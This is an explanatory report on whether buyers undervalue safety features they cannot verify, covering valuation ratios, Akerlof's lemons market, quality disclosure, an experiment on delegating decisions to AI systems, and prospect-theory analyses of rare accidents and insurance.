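# Do buyers undervalue safety they cannot verify? Evidence from consumer products and AI systems

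## What it means to undervalue safety

In economics, buyers undervalue a product feature when the most they would pay for it is less than it is worth to them. The feature might be a stronger car door, a heater that switches itself off when it falls over, or a limit on what an AI assistant does with a user's private conversations. Undervaluation is a mistake by the buyer's own standards, so the claim that buyers undervalue safety is narrower than the common complaint that people don't care enough about it. Someone who has good reason to care little about a safety feature does not undervalue it.

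Economists have debated such mistakes longest in the case of energy. In 1979 Jerry Hausman studied how households chose air conditioners and found that they gave up large savings on future electricity bills to avoid a modestly higher purchase price. *Paternalism and Energy Efficiency* (Allcott, 2014) reviews the work that followed and discusses the American fuel-economy standards for 2012 to 2016. In assessing those standards, regulators counted about $15 billion a year in gains to drivers who would not have chosen the more economical cars. Without those gains, the standards would have cost more than they were worth, even after counting the benefits to everyone else.

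Suppliers respond to what buyers will pay, so buyers' mistakes can affect what suppliers develop. Greene (2010), in a discussion paper for the International Transport Forum, reasoned that if car markets systematically undervalue fuel economy, manufacturers will probably do too little research into saving fuel. The same concern applies to safety, and more recently to AI systems, whose safety few customers can check.

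### What a buyer can check

To judge whether buyers value a feature correctly, it helps to know whether they can observe it. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished a brand's search qualities, which a shopper can determine by inspection before buying, from its experience qualities, which a shopper cannot. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, gave the style of a dress as an example of a search quality and the taste of canned tuna as an example of an experience quality. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which buyers cannot reliably judge even after use. Their typical example was a repair.

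A car has features of all three kinds. Its colour is a search attribute, which anyone can check in the showroom. Its comfort on a four-hour drive is mostly an experience attribute, though a test drive gives some idea. Its behaviour in a rare crash is a credence attribute for nearly all buyers, because most never have such a crash, and those who do cannot know how a different car would have fared in the same collision.

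The word "credence" has picked up two meanings, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, separate. In one strand of the literature, customers do not know what they need, although they can feel the result. A driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether the mechanic also replaced a part that was working. In the other strand, customers know exactly what they want and cannot observe whether they got it, as with tuna that fishermen claim to have caught without harming dolphins. Safety fits the latter meaning better: nobody is in doubt about wanting brakes that work in an emergency. (The tuna also shows that these categories describe features and not whole products, since one can holds an experience quality and a credence quality at once.)

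Some evidence indicates that what customers get depends on how well they can judge it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a member of a physician's family to undergo one of seven major operations. The comparison is only suggestive, because doctors and their families may differ from other people in their health or their willingness to have surgery.

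An attribute can also change category. A published crash-test score lets shoppers look up part of a car's safety, which would otherwise be a credence attribute. Without any such check, buyers have reason to discount every seller's claim, which can drive good products off the market.

### The valuation ratio

The benchmark for undervaluation is a fraction, the valuation ratio, written m:

m = willingness to pay for a feature ÷ the feature's expected, discounted benefit to the same buyer

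"Expected" means the benefit counts in proportion to its probability. "Discounted" means benefits years away count for less than benefits now, because the buyer could have used the money for something else in the meantime. A ratio of 1 means the buyer values the feature in full, a ratio below 1 means undervaluation, and a ratio above 1 means overvaluation. Allcott uses essentially the same quantity for energy costs and writes it as γ.

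Suppose a safety feature lowers the buyer's chance of a $100,000 injury while driving by 1 in 2,000 each year. The expected benefit to the buyer is $50 a year, or about $400 over ten years at a 4 percent discount rate. Suppose the feature also prevents $600 of harm to pedestrians and other drivers, and the buyer will pay $240 for it. Then m is 240 ÷ 400, or 0.6. The buyer's offer is $760 less than the feature's total value of $1,000. Undervaluation accounts for $160 of that shortfall, and external harm, meaning harm to people other than the buyer and the seller, accounts for the other $600.

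Which of the two parts prevents a sale depends on the price. If the feature costs $300, the buyer turns down something that would have left him better off, and correcting his mistake is enough to produce a sale. If it costs $700, he will refuse it even if he makes no mistakes, although it is worth more than that when the harm it prevents to others is counted. Consumer education can't change that decision, so an analysis of suppliers' investment has to treat external harm separately.

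The weak point of the ratio is its denominator, because the benefit has to be estimated and the result can depend entirely on that estimate. At a discount rate of 16 percent instead of 4, the same $50 a year is worth only about $240 today, and the buyer who seemed to undervalue the feature by 40 percent values it almost exactly right. If engineers have overstated the risk reduction by a factor of two, the benefit at 4 percent is $200 and m is 1.2.

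Any estimate of m depends on a judgment about the right discount rate. Allcott reports that his work with Nathan Wozny on used-car prices gave a ratio of 0.76 with a discount rate of 6 percent, roughly what car buyers pay on loans or could earn on savings. With a rate of 15 percent, the same prices gave a ratio of 1.

### Four buyers at the same price

Now take four buyers, each of whom refuses to pay more than $240 for a safety feature.

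The doubter would gain $400 from the feature if it works as the seller claims, but she cannot check and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it does. Her expected gain is 60 percent of $400, or $240, so her offer is sensible given what she knows.

The buyer who misjudges the risk has good evidence that the feature works and would also gain $400 from it. But he treats a risk of 1 in 2,000 as if it were close to zero, or gives it little thought, and so values the feature at $240.

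Another buyer is considering a car with a softer bonnet, which mainly protects pedestrians. Of the bonnet's $1,000 in benefits, $240 goes to him and $760 to strangers. He is willing to pay the full $240 for his share.

The last buyer drives little. She has read the test results and worked out her risk, and the feature really is worth $240 to her.

Only the misjudger undervalues safety in the strict sense. The pedestrian case and the light driver both have a ratio of 1. The doubter is a borderline case, since her ratio is 0.6 against what the feature will actually do for her and 1 against what she can know. Allcott groups missing information and faulty judgment together as "mistakes" because both lead people to choices that do not serve them best. This report separates them because they call for different remedies. A trustworthy test would immediately raise what the doubter will pay to $400,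 but it might not help the misjudger, who already believes the feature works.

A seller who sees only the offers cannot tell these people apart, and neither can an economist who sees only the sales, but the difference matters for policy. Suppose the feature costs $350 and the government offers a $160 subsidy to make up for buyers' mistakes. The misjudger now pays $190 for something worth $400 to him. He gains $210, or $50 after subtracting the taxpayers' $160. The light driver also buys the feature, which uses $350 of resources to give her something worth $240. In Allcott's model, the best subsidy equals the average mistake among buyers who are close to undecided at the going price, so showing that some consumers are biased is not enough to set it.

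Even within the misjudging group, one ratio can have several origins. Allcott works through a market where everyone gives future savings 60 percent of their proper weight, another where everyone believes the savings are 60 percent of their true size, and another where 60 percent of buyers count the savings in full while the rest ignore them. Under his simplifying assumptions, market prices respond to energy costs identically in all of them, with a ratio of 0.6. (The percentages are illustrative; his model uses letters.)

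Light bulbs are a real-world case of the same puzzle. A compact fluorescent bulb saved about $40 over its eight-year life compared with the traditional bulb it replaced, yet as of 2010 only 28 percent of the American sockets that could take one had one. Perhaps people hadn't noticed the savings, or perhaps they had but disliked the light. To find out, Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky had people choose between the two bulbs at a series of prices, gave some of them plain facts about running costs, and had everyone choose again. If someone offers much more for the fluorescent bulb after reading the facts, their first offer was low partly because they lacked them. The method works only if the information corrects the mistake without also persuading people. No test can decisively confirm that it does, which Allcott regards as the method's main drawback. Information also doesn't change the choice of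 a buyer who knows the savings but puts too little weight on the future.

Researchers can also ask about beliefs directly, without using prices. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people first made choices in nine problems about risk, delay, fairness and strategy. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, when acting for a human user in the same problems, and earned a small bonus for each prediction within 10 percent. A wrong prediction is a misjudgment of the chatbot, regardless of what the person would have paid for it.

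### Safety that buyers already pay for

AI adds a further complication, because much of what developers (the companies that train AI models) count as safety is also performance. A model that follows instructions is both safer and a better product than one that ignores them. A firm will pay for an AI agent that tidies up its customer records without deleting them, even if it has no interest in safety. Similarly, people pay for good brakes partly because a car that stops well is pleasant to drive.

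So a high price for a reliable model is poor evidence that buyers value safety, and strong demand for reliable models does not rule out undervaluation. The dispute is about the safety that buyers do not get by paying for performance. This plausibly includes a model's resistance to people who want to misuse it against others, its behaviour in situations too rare to show up in a trial, and the work of finding out whether it has dangerous abilities. A valuation ratio makes sense for the parts that protect the customer. But much of this safety protects people who are not party to the sale, and a buyer who offers little for that may not be making a mistake.

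Whether a property counts as performance or as part of the remainder can depend on the buyer. A model's tendency to stay within its permissions matters little to a customer who uses it to draft emails and a lot to one who gives it access to a bank account. Any estimate of what buyers pay for "AI safety" therefore depends on where the researcher has drawn the line between the two.

### Asking people and watching them

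Researchers estimate willingness to pay either from people's answers to hypothetical choices (stated preference) or from what people buy (revealed preference).

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) is a good example of a stated preference study. Respondents chose between subscription plans with randomly varied privacy features and prices. The researchers estimated how much each feature, and each extra dollar, changed the chance that someone would pick a plan. They then divided the feature's effect by the dollar's effect to get the feature's value in dollars. People would pay $11.20 a month to stop humans reviewing their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their data out of training.

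This method is useful because it can put a price on features that no company sells separately, but people making hypothetical choices don't have to pay the $11.20. The survey also draws their attention to a feature they might never have considered while shopping. It asks them to assume that the company keeps its promise, which subscribers can't check in the case of human review. And $11.20 is only the numerator of the valuation ratio. Without an estimate of what human review costs the person whose conversations are read, the figure is compatible with undervaluation, overvaluation or neither.

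Using real money helps with the first of these problems. The usual technique is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) applies to an AI tool. Participants bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that pays $0.50 if they succeed. The experimenter then draws a price at random. Anyone who bid at least that much pays the drawn price, not their bid, and everyone else goes without the tool. Under these rules, participants do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them. Someone who values it at $0.25 but bids $0.40 may pay $0.35 for it, and someone who bids only $0.10 may miss it at $0.20. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses a similar rule for weekly subscriptions to AI assistants, but sets the price at the cost of providing the service.

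A small payoff also makes the ratio easy to compute. If the tool succeeds 80 percent of the time, the chance is worth $0.40, and a bid of $0.24 gives a ratio of 0.6 (leaving aside effort and any dislike of gambling). The method gets people to bid what they think the chance is worth, but people who underestimate the tool will still bid too little. It is also hard to see how to use the method for a harm that affects one user in a hundred thousand.

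Revealed-preference studies observe choices with real stakes, but real products differ in several ways at once. Allcott's example is the economy rental car, which uses little fuel but also lacks comforts, not all of which appear in the researcher's data. A naive comparison would mistake people's dislike of cheap seats for indifference to fuel economy. Better studies follow the same car models over time as petrol prices change, or use an unplanned event. The US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER, 2019) summarised a study of one such event, in which prices of the affected cars fell by 1.2 percent, just under $300, after a correction to their published fuel-economy figures. The researchers took this as a sign that buyers undervalue fuel economy. But the economist James Sallee and his co-authors, using data from used-car auctions, found that prices moved about one for one with future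 fuel costs. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they acknowledged that other reasonable assumptions could raise or lower their estimate.

Fuel is close to the easiest case for measuring undervaluation, because drivers pay for it every few weeks and a researcher can look up the price. Allcott points out that researchers cannot make the comparison with purchase price for features with no money value, such as the amount of jam in a yogurt. Safety falls somewhere between these cases. A researcher can estimate the benefit of a safer car, but must first estimate how likely a crash is and how much the avoided injury is worth, and an error in either estimate causes an error in m.

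## When buyers cannot tell safe products from unsafe ones

The skeptical buyer who offered $240 for a $400 feature acted sensibly, since she could not check the seller's claim. But if every buyer is equally cautious, sellers whose claims are true cannot recover their costs and may stop making safe products.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), a short paper about used cars, is the standard account of how this happens ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). When George Akerlof shared the 2001 economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the paper probably the most important single contribution to its field.

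### Akerlof's argument in numbers

Suppose half the boilers on sale are safe and worth $1,000 each to a buyer. The other half have a hidden defect and are worth $600. Buyers know these proportions but cannot tell one boiler from another, so they offer the average, $800. A safe boiler costs $850 to make and an unsafe one costs $500. The makers of safe boilers would lose $50 on every sale, so they leave the market. Buyers soon realise that only unsafe boilers remain and cut their offers to $600, which still gives the remaining makers a profit of $100 per boiler.

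Buyers in this example value safety fully, since they would pay the whole $400 extra for a boiler they knew to be safe, a valuation ratio of 1. But because they cannot tell which boilers are safe, they will pay only for the average, and makers of safe and unsafe boilers receive the same price. If one of 1,000 equal-sized makers switches from unsafe boilers to safe ones, the average value rises by 40 cents, while the switch costs that maker $350 a boiler. In Akerlof's terms, the returns to good quality go mainly to "the entire group whose statistic is affected".

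Buyers who end up with unsafe boilers pay $600 for something worth $600, so they are not cheated. The loss is the $150 of value that each safe boiler would have created, since it is worth $1,000 and costs $850. Akerlof similarly argued that the cost of dishonest trade includes both the victims' losses and the honest business it drives out.

The outcome depends on the starting share of safe boilers. If five-eighths were safe, buyers would offer $850 and the makers of safe boilers would break even. With a higher share, they would profit. But a high starting share keeps safe boilers on the market only while makers can't change what they build. A maker who can choose still saves $350 a boiler by making unsafe ones, and his choice barely affects the price. In Akerlof's own example, the sellers are private owners whose cars are already good or bad, so they decide only whether to sell.

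Trade can stop entirely in a market with many grades of quality. Akerlof imagined cars whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to be sold. At a price of 1, however, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 want to sell. The average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better cars withdraw, the average quality falls to 0.375, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three-quarters of the price to buyers, so no car is sold.

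The market collapses only if sellers know more than buyers. Akerlof showed that trade goes ahead when both sides have the same estimates of quality, even if those estimates are poor. If boiler makers could not tell which of their boilers had the defect, they would have no reason to withdraw the good ones. The average boiler would cost $675 to make and sell for $800. That is better than collapse, but a maker who improved his boilers and could not show it would still earn nothing for the improvement.

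### How little use reveals about rare failures

In Akerlof's model, car owners know more than buyers because they have driven their cars for a while. This assumption is reasonable for a gearbox that slips or an engine that burns oil, but it works badly for a failure that most owners never see.

Take a buyer who thinks his boiler is equally likely to be a safe one, which fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses, or an unsafe one, which fails once in 1,000. He uses it 100 times without trouble. A safe boiler would get through 100 uses 99.0 percent of the time and an unsafe one 90.5 percent of the time, so his experience is only slightly more likely if the boiler is safe. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, his confidence that it is safe becomes

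0.990 ÷ (0.990 + 0.905) ≈ 0.52

He began at 50 percent and is now at 52. If he bought the same model again at the values used above, his offer would rise from $800 to $809.

After 1,000 uses without trouble, the buyer would be 71 percent confident, and he would need about 3,270 to reach 95 percent. He would learn even less from each use if failures were rarer. If the two rates were one in a million and one in 100,000, 100 trouble-free uses would raise his confidence from 50 percent to 50.02 percent.

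A single failure is much more informative. If the boiler failed on its next use after the first 100, his confidence that it was a safe one would fall to about 10 percent, but he would already have had the accident he wanted to avoid.

Owners as a group know far more than any one of them. Ten thousand owners who each used their boiler 100 times would see roughly 100 failures if the model were safe and 1,000 if it were not. But the manufacturer, which handles complaints and returns, is often the only party able to collect their reports. This restores the knowledge gap between seller and buyer that Akerlof's argument requires.

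It also weakens some of the protections he described. He wrote that brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future, but customers cannot retaliate over a defect they have not noticed. Guarantees shift the risk to the seller, but a boiler guarantee usually covers replacing a faulty boiler, not the damage it does to the house.

### Why silence might give bad sellers away

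Sellers of safe products can respond by proving that their products are safe. Lecture notes from MIT describe Akerlof's result and a "full disclosure principle" as roughly inverses of each other. Economists usually call the reasoning behind the disclosure principle unravelling.

Suppose four sellers have products worth $1,000, $900, $800 and $700, and each can prove its quality for free. If none of them publishes proof, buyers offer the average, $850. The best seller can earn more by publishing proof and charging $1,000. Buyers then offer $800, the average of the other three, so the $900 seller publishes too. The average of the last two is $750, so the $800 seller also publishes. Only the worst seller stays silent, and buyers can infer that its product is worth $700.

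Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and a paper by Paul Milgrom both set out versions of this argument in 1981. If the argument holds, a government does not need to make sellers disclose anything. In the boiler market, the safe makers would prove their boilers are safe, charge $1,000 and stay in business.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the theory and lists eight assumptions behind it, several of them strong. For instance, sellers must know the quality of their own products and be able to prove it at no cost. Buyers must know the range of quality on the market and draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. Most of these assumptions are hard to meet when the quality in question is safety.

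If proof costs each of the four sellers $120, the $1,000 seller still publishes it, because the $880 left over is more than the $800 buyers would offer for a product without proof. The $900 seller would be left with $780, so it publishes nothing. Three of the four sellers now offer no proof, and buyers can no longer infer that a seller without proof has the worst product. In the boiler market, the safe makers have a margin of only $150, so if proof costs more than that per boiler they leave, just as they did when they had no way to prove safety.

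Some sellers have never tested their products and so have no results to publish. Once buyers know this, a seller with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one that never tested. Requiring sellers to publish every result could prevent this, but Dranove and Jin point to theoretical work in which such a rule leads firms to gather less information. They give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects.

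**Some claims cannot be verified.** Unravelling works only if a bad seller cannot imitate a good one's proof. Any maker can print "fails less than once in 10,000 uses" on a box. A tester who starts from even odds would need 3,270 uses without a failure, the same number as the owner, to be 95 percent sure that a boiler is the safe kind. More than a quarter of safe boilers would fail at least once in that many uses. Testers can often do better by inspecting the design or running many units at once, but shoppers then have to trust them.

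Buyers may not be suspicious enough when a seller withholds information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which one player held information and could reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and held back bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough when they were told nothing, unless they got repeated feedback, and the informed players on average guessed their reactions accurately. Dranove and Jin describe similar patterns outside the laboratory. Restaurants have not usually published their hygiene reports until regulators made them, and patients may go on believing that their own hospital is above average when it publishes no score.

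Unlike the other failures, this last one involves a real mistake by buyers. Suppose makers of safe boilers can prove their quality for free, but buyers assume a boiler without proof is of average quality and offer $800 for it. They will pay only $200 more for a boiler with proof, although it is worth $400 more to them, so their valuation ratio for proven safety is 0.5. The maker of an unsafe boiler then earns $300 per sale, while the maker of a safe one earns $150.

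Sellers can also stay silent for reasons unrelated to cost or confusion. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) showed that when products have several attributes and buyers want different things, a high-quality firm may not disclose its quality even if doing so is free. Disclosure can make buyers more sensitive to price, which intensifies competition and lowers every firm's profits. Disclosure by one seller can also harm the whole trade. Dranove and Jin think this explains why no cigarette company wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its cigarettes were less harmful than the rest.

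### An experiment with a market for AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment based on Akerlof's problem. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions, ten in each of three tasks: judging whether a photograph showed skin cancer, deciding whether to approve a loan, and judging whether a hotel review was genuine. In every round, participants could decide alone or delegate the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents, and participants learned after each round whether the answer was right.

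Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones, the lemons, 15 percent. The lemons were thus worse than a coin toss and far worse than most real products that reach customers. The researchers replaced the pool of systems after every round, so participants could not find a good system and stay with it. They could learn only how common lemons were.

The researchers varied the number of lemons in the pool (three, six or nine out of ten) and what participants could see. Without disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they saw an accuracy score from testing, which was high for every good system and for one lemon in three. With full disclosure, they also saw the quality of the data behind each system, which identified the lemons with certainty. The conditions with no disclosure and partial disclosure each had 50 participants per pool. Full disclosure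 had 30 participants and used only the pool with nine lemons.

As a benchmark, Erlei and colleagues used a person who cares only about expected earnings and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. They assumed that people would be right 55 percent of the time on their own, which is worth 16.5 coins a round. Delegating makes sense only when it is worth more than that. The table gives the expected coins that follow from their accuracy figures, beside the share of decisions that people actually delegated. (Some values in the paper's own payoff table differ, but they lead to the same choices.)

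| Lemons in the pool of ten | Coins per round from a system picked at random | Coins per round from a system with a high score | Decisions delegated, no and partial disclosure combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.3 | 24.2 | 60% |
| 6 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 48% |
| 9 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 33% |

A person following the benchmark would delegate every decision when there were three lemons and none when there were nine. With six, the right choice would depend on whether the scores were visible. Participants' choices shifted in the right direction, but by much too little.

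Without disclosure, participants overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates did not improve significantly over the 30 rounds, even though the pools performed very differently. Out of ten delegated decisions, a participant could expect about seven correct answers in the best pool and about two in the worst. Erlei and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people struggled to judge an algorithm's predictions both before and after using them, and in which explanations could make their judgments worse.

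Accuracy scores changed which systems people chose but not how often they delegated. Participants who saw the scores picked fewer lemons in all the pools. They earned about 36 more coins per ten-round task when there were three lemons and 24 more when there were six. With nine lemons the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance. A partial signal therefore helped unless most systems were lemons. In that case, even a high score left a three-in-four chance of choosing a lemon, and people still delegated too much.

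Participants given full disclosure could identify a good system with certainty, and they almost always chose one when they delegated. Yet they delegated only 57.7 percent of their decisions, even though the good systems were right 90 percent of the time. As a result, the average participant lost 147 coins (about 50 cents), roughly a fifth of what delegating everything would have earned. If that loss is measured against full delegation, participants were right on only about half of the decisions they made themselves.

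Risk aversion is a poor explanation, although the researchers mention it as a possibility. Both options paid 30 coins for a correct answer, but one offered a 90 percent chance of winning them and the other a smaller chance, so cautious people and risk-takers should both prefer the first. Across the whole experiment, people's stated willingness to take risks did not explain how often they delegated. Erlei and colleagues also suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and distrust of AI, but their experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. The exact percentage is also uncertain because the group had only 30 people.

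Fully informed participants readily preferred good AI systems to bad ones, but they undervalued using any AI system at all. The experiment tested how buyers behave in a lemons market with fixed supply. It had no prices and no sellers who could leave, so it could not show whether good suppliers would earn a premium or go out of business.

The hidden attribute was accuracy on new data, not safety. The scores were based on test data, but participants could see the effects of accuracy on new data within seconds of every decision. Dangerous failures are rarer, and the person using the system often doesn't see them. Erlei and colleagues expect that people might underestimate such risks even under full disclosure, and they leave that for future experiments.

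## Loss aversion, delay and small probabilities

Some buyers misvalue a product even when they know exactly what it does. They may dislike losing money more than they like gaining it, give extra weight to the present, or treat a small chance as larger or smaller than it is. Economists have used all of these habits to explain why households pass up energy savings, but loss aversion mostly does not hold back spending on safety in the same way.

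### How prospect theory values a gamble

The standard theory of choice under risk, expected utility theory, multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory as a better description of how people choose. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), they revised the theory and estimated its parameters.

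In prospect theory, people judge each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually their situation before the choice. A value function turns dollars into felt value:

gain of x dollars: v = x^0.88

loss of x dollars: v = −2.25 × x^0.88

The 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. Because the exponent is below 1, each further dollar counts a little less than the one before, so losing $4 million is less than twice as bad as losing $2 million. This declining sensitivity makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble to escape a certain loss.

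A weighting function then replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^c ÷ (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

The constant c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1 percent chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4 percent, and a 90 percent chance gets about 77 percent. (The 1992 version applies the weights to cumulative probabilities, which makes no difference in the simple gambles below.)

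These numbers are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. In three one-hour sessions, the students chose between gambles and certain amounts, which let the researchers find the certain amount each student considered equivalent to each gamble. The median student treated a 5 percent chance of losing $100 like a certain loss of $8, although the expected loss is $5. A 95 percent chance of losing $100 was treated like a certain loss of $84, which is less than the expected loss of $95. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the median student wanted an even chance of winning $202.

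Every student received a flat $25, so none of them lost money. Tversky and Kahneman defended this by citing other experiments in which real stakes had not changed the main findings. A more serious limitation for safety is that their weighting formula fits well only for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent. They wrote that very small probabilities "can be either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether".

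### Why an uncertain saving looks like a bad bet

An energy-saving product costs more upfront, and nobody knows in advance how much money it will save the buyer. Greene (2011), in *Uncertainty, loss aversion, and markets for energy efficiency*, argued that this uncertainty, combined with loss aversion, is the main reason markets undervalue energy savings.

Suppose a fuel-efficient car costs an extra $1,000 and has an equal chance of saving $400 or $2,000 in fuel, in today's money. The buyer will end up either $600 worse off or $1,000 better off, an average gain of $200. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, and we ignore the exponent and the probability weights, the possible gain contributes half of 1,000, or +500, and the possible loss contributes half of 600, times 2.25, or −675. The total is −175, so the buyer refuses. Under the full formulas, the buyer also refuses, and the offer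 is as unattractive as a certain loss of about $75.

The most this buyer would pay for the savings is about $890. They are worth $1,200 on average, so his valuation ratio is 0.74.

That figure depends heavily on the details. If the savings were either $1,100 or $1,300, the average would be the same but the buyer could not lose money, so loss aversion would not affect the decision. A buyer who weighted losses only 1.6 times as heavily as gains would also accept the original offer, because the gain would count for 500 and the loss for 480.

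Greene had worked out a fuller version in his 2010 discussion paper, for a car whose fuel economy rises from 28 to 35 miles per gallon. He assigned probability distributions to petrol prices, yearly mileage, the car's lifetime, the cost of the technology and the gap between official and actual fuel economy. The improvement was worth $405 to the buyer on average, but there was a 5 percent chance of losing more than $1,556. When he applied the 1992 value function to the possible outcomes, the average fell to −32. In this example, a loss-averse buyer would not find a fuel economy improvement of any size worthwhile.

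Greene pointed out that this matches carmakers' reports that customers will pay for only two to four years of fuel savings. The match only weakly supports his explanation, because impatient buyers and buyers short of cash would behave in much the same way. He also cites detailed interviews with 57 Californian households, which found almost nobody who thought in terms of payback periods.

Greene's calculation also left out the probability weights. *Explaining the Energy Efficiency Gap* (Häckel, Pfosser and Tränkler, 2017) includes them and applies the whole theory to insulating a house. In its results, investment fell further below what an expected-utility maximiser would choose as the savings became riskier and the work more expensive. Both studies are simulations that assume the buyer's psychology. They show that loss aversion could produce undervaluation of about the right size.

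### The same theory applied to a rare accident

Greene's buyer can avoid all risk by not buying. A safety feature reverses this, because going without it is the gamble.

Suppose a feature costs $300 and removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that would cost the buyer $4 million. The expected loss without the feature is $400, so it is worth buying even for someone who cares only about the average cost. Compared with the buyer's current position, both the certain $300 and the small chance of losing $4 million are losses, so the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 multiplies both and cancels out.

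The exponent turns the $300 into 151 and the $4 million into about 645,000. The formula gives a 1 in 10,000 chance a decision weight of about 17 in 10,000, so the gamble has a value of −1,119. Paying the $300 has a value of −151, which is much better, so the buyer pays.

This result comes entirely from overweighting the small probability. A buyer who took 1 in 10,000 at face value would not buy the feature, because the exponent shrinks a $4 million loss proportionally far more than a $300 one, and the gamble would count as only 65. A buyer who rounded the chance down to zero would pay nothing. The table compares the three buyers with the $400 that the feature is worth on average.

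| How the buyer treats a 1 in 10,000 chance | How bad it feels to go without | Most the buyer would pay | Valuation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overweights it, as the 1992 formula implies | 1,119 | about $2,900 | about 7 |
| Takes it at face value | 65 | about $110 | about 0.3 |
| Rounds it down to zero | 0 | $0 | 0 |

The $2,900 is not a realistic prediction, since 1 in 10,000 is 500 times smaller than the lowest probability at which the formula fits well. But a buyer would pay $300 even if they treated the chance as only slightly more than 2 in 10,000.

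Buyers who overweight small probabilities also discount safety claims they cannot check by more than their doubt alone would justify. Suppose a feature removes a 1 in 10,000 risk if it works, and a buyer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it does. Buying it cuts her risk by 60 percent, to 0.4 in 10,000, but the decision weight falls by only 47 percent because the weighting function is steepest near zero. She therefore gives the feature 47 percent of the credit she would give one that certainly works, rather than 60 percent.

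Loss aversion matters again when the reference point changes. Suppose the feature comes as standard and the dealer offers $300 off for a car without it. The buyer now values the discount at about 150 and the loss of the feature at 2.25 times 1,119, or about 2,500, and so keeps the feature.

The same shift reverses the buyer's choice in the fuel example. If the economical car is the standard one, a buyer who takes the cheaper model gains $1,000 now and gives up fuel savings of $400 or $2,000, leaving him $600 ahead or $1,000 behind. Those outcomes count as +300 and −1,125, so he keeps the economical car, even though he refused to pay extra for it before.

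In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) found that changing the description of hypothetical insurance policies could lead people to make choices that violate basic laws of probability and value. They also gave examples from insurance markets that suggest buyers do the same with their own money.

### What people pay to avoid rare losses

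Prospect theory does not predict whether a given buyer will overweight a rare accident or ignore it. Insurance experiments can test this because the experimenter can state the odds and participants have no doubt that the protection works.

In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, with probabilities between 1 and 90 percent. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1 percent, where the expected loss was 4 cents and some people bid nothing while others bid much more. When the researchers raised the loss to $40 and kept the probability at 1 percent, the bids split again, and the split lasted through 50 rounds.

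An average would hide this pattern. If half the participants bid nothing and half bid $1.60 for insurance worth 40 cents, the average bid is 80 cents, a valuation ratio of 2, but each participant's own ratio is either 0 or 4. A company that priced the insurance at 60 cents because of that average would lose half its expected customers, and a regulator who concluded that people overvalue protection would be wrong about the half who bid nothing.

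Unsurprisingly, people's bids did not converge with experience. With a 1 percent chance of loss in each round, there is about a 60 percent chance of no loss in fifty rounds. Someone who bid nothing would usually have seen no reason to change, much like the boiler owner who learns almost nothing from 100 trouble-free uses.

The split also persists when the stakes are larger. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment with large sums and very small probabilities, in which many people would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the experimenters gave vague odds instead of exact ones, fewer people refused to pay, and the rest offered more. Buyers of real safety features almost never know the exact odds, so experiments that state them may exaggerate how many buyers ignore a risk.

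People are just as divided outside the laboratory. Many have placed very high values on avoiding hazardous waste. Yet in 1978 the economist Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues reported that many people refused to insure against floods, which are objectively the greater risk.

In the laboratory studies in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against rare large ones. Researchers have proposed two explanations. One is that each extra dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, as with the buyer in the table who would pay only $110. The other is that people do not protect themselves against losses below some threshold of probability, as with the buyer who would pay nothing. *Regulating Consumer Demand in Insurance Markets* describes similar habits among real customers, who like low deductibles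 and cover against small losses.

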